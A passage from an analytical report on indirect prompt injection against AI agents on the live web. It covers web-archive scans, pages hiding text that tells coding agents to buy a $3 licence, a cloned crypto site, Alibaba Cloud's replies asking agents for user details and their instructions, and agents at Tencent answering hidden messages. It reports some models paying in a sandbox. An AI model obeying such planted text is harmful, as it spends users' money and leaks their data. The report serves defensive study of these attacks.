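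The rate is also low because little effort went into writing the injections. Those that Perplexity's deployed agent encountered succeeded at a similarly low rate when researchers replayed them unchanged, but many times more often after revision. The 1.6% therefore reflects the quality of the injections people have planted so far and is a poor guide to how models would cope with a skilled attacker.

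### Google's scan

Google also searched Common Crawl, and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the raw matches were again harmless material about prompt injection.

The remaining injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, advice on how to summarise a page, and attempts to deter AI. One page tried to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading, which would waste their time. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files. Google describes these as simple and thinks the deletion attempt was unlikely to work. It saw few signs of the stronger data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

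The two searches support each other, because separate teams using different checks found mostly crude text, little of it written with a serious aim. But both teams searched the same archive, so both missed whatever it leaves out.

Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly editions vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for their size. The trend is plausible but can't support a forecast.

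### Pages that ask agents for money

Security companies have looked for more serious cases in data from their own products. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described twelve cases, including pages meant to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a stranger. One page advertised military glasses and contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad.

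Unit 42 concludes that criminals are actively using these attacks, though it knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled an ad checker in real use. The conclusion is fair if "using" includes failed attempts, which CERT/CC's scale would also count.

Its severity ratings also need careful interpretation. It bases them on what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no agent could or would carry it out. The most common aims in its data were producing irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%), but it doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages.

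Unit 42 also found that the most common way to deliver an injection was to put it in plain view (38%), whereas 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were hidden. The figures probably differ because the teams looked in different places and classified their cases differently, so neither should be taken as typical of the whole web.

In mid-2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. The first pushed fake software documentation up the search results. Hidden text in it told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The second was a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text claiming that the copy was the official site.

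Zscaler tested both pages on its own agent, using 26 models. Four models paid on the first page: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The money was fake, and the agent's payment tool had no spending limit and required no human approval. The result shows that the text can work on some current models when neither safeguard is in place.

On the second page, no model was fooled when it could compare the copy with the real site. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. A browser could therefore prevent some of these mistakes by giving the agent a trusted list of official addresses.

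The first campaign is one of the few where outsiders can look for victims, because anyone can see payments into a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker's wallet had received money, but never the small sum that the page requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The payments probably came from something else. This suggests that few or no agents had paid in cryptocurrency, but some may have paid by card, which the page also accepted and outsiders can't see.

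The reports overlap, so their cases can't simply be added up. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's report is also on Zscaler's list, and Zscaler links it to a single GitHub account with ten repositories advertising similar sites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten further injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites.

### When a legitimate company plants the instructions

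In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending instructions to its customers' AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using the company's command-line tool through an agent when ordinary queries began to fail. Some of the replies contained a long block of text addressed to the agent, with instructions to provide the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

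The company said that frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered its defences against automated abuse, and that it would stop returning such prompts. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the prompt after a single request. The defences may have flagged the account after an earlier hour of heavy use.

The developer sent nothing back. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had complied, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data.

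A scan of public web pages would not have found this case, because the text appeared only in replies to a customer's own tool. A list of approved sites wouldn't have blocked it either, since the replies came from the service the customer meant to use. The case also shows how hard it is to sort injections by intent, because Alibaba Cloud describes the prompts as a security measure, but a thief would want much of the same information.

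Another case, from October 2026, is the clearest example of live agents acting on hidden text outside a laboratory. Amir (2026), in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, reports that agents being tested at Tencent tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. Researchers hid a message for the agents, and the agents replied. Udinmwen (2026), in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud*, adds that Tencent attributed the activity to third-party AI testing.

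The people who planted this message were investigating the agents, and the replies did no reported harm. But a criminal could use the same method. These agents were working on the real web, and nobody stopped them from answering a stranger.

### From planted text to a harmed user

The table separates the three events for each report.

| Report | Text planted on live systems | Agent obeyed | Person harmed |
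|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections | In 81 of 5,200 controlled summaries | Not measured |
| Google | Yes, without totals | Not tested | None reported |
| Unit 42 | Yes, twelve cases described | No confirmed success against ad checkers | None reported |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | Four of 26 models paid, in a sandbox | No matching payment in the attacker's wallet |
| The Hacker News, on Alibaba Cloud | Yes, as the company confirmed | Unknown | None reported |
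| Amir, on the agents at Tencent | Yes, by researchers | Yes, live agents replied | None reported |

Secondary accounts often fail to distinguish attacks that were found from attacks that worked. AI News (2026) reported that public pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed this to Google's researchers, but Google's post doesn't describe any hijacked agents.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in a database of AI incidents, claims that the two campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, and therefore classes them as an incident with real harm. Zscaler had reported only sandbox payments. The database carries a warning that its contents aren't the OECD's official view, but anyone who used its entries to count harmful incidents would include this one, even though nobody has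 identified a victim.

### Why is there so little confirmed harm?

One explanation is that these attacks aren't profitable. Google suggests that criminals weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently a hijacked AI often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

The attacker's reward can be small. Suppose 10,000 agents read the page selling a $3 licence, and 1 in 100 of them can pay without a person's approval (both figures are invented). If 15% of those agents pay, roughly the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test, the attacker makes $45. Earning a living this way would take far more visits or a much larger payment. Fooling people directly may be easier, and the licence page tried to do that too.

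This explanation fits the crude text that every search has found. It would stop being true if more people let agents spend money unsupervised, or if attackers chose more valuable targets, such as passwords or company documents, which can be worth far more than $3.

The other explanation is that harm occurs but goes unnoticed. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user has no reason to look for a problem. Someone who noticed an odd $3 charge might blame a stolen card. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the sums low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Official lists of exploited flaws would rarely include such cases.

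Attackers also have reasons to avoid the places where researchers look. A malicious email sent to one company's agent, for example, never appears in a web archive. The developer found Alibaba Cloud's prompts only by reading what the service had sent to the agent, which most users never do.

But widespread losses would be hard to hide completely. Security companies are looking for victims and would benefit commercially from finding one. They have publicised sandbox payments and pages that no agent is known to have obeyed, so they would surely have publicised any real theft they found. The partial wallet check also found nothing.

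The first explanation is more convincing for crude text on public pages. These searches didn't cover email, private messages or attacks aimed at a single organisation, so there isn't enough evidence available to tell which of the two explanations is better in those cases.

The companies that run agents could answer much of this question by publishing figures from their own records on how many tasks exposed the agent to planted text, how often the agent followed it, and how often the harmful action was completed. Perplexity has collected injections from live browsing, but nobody outside the company knows how often its own agent followed them.
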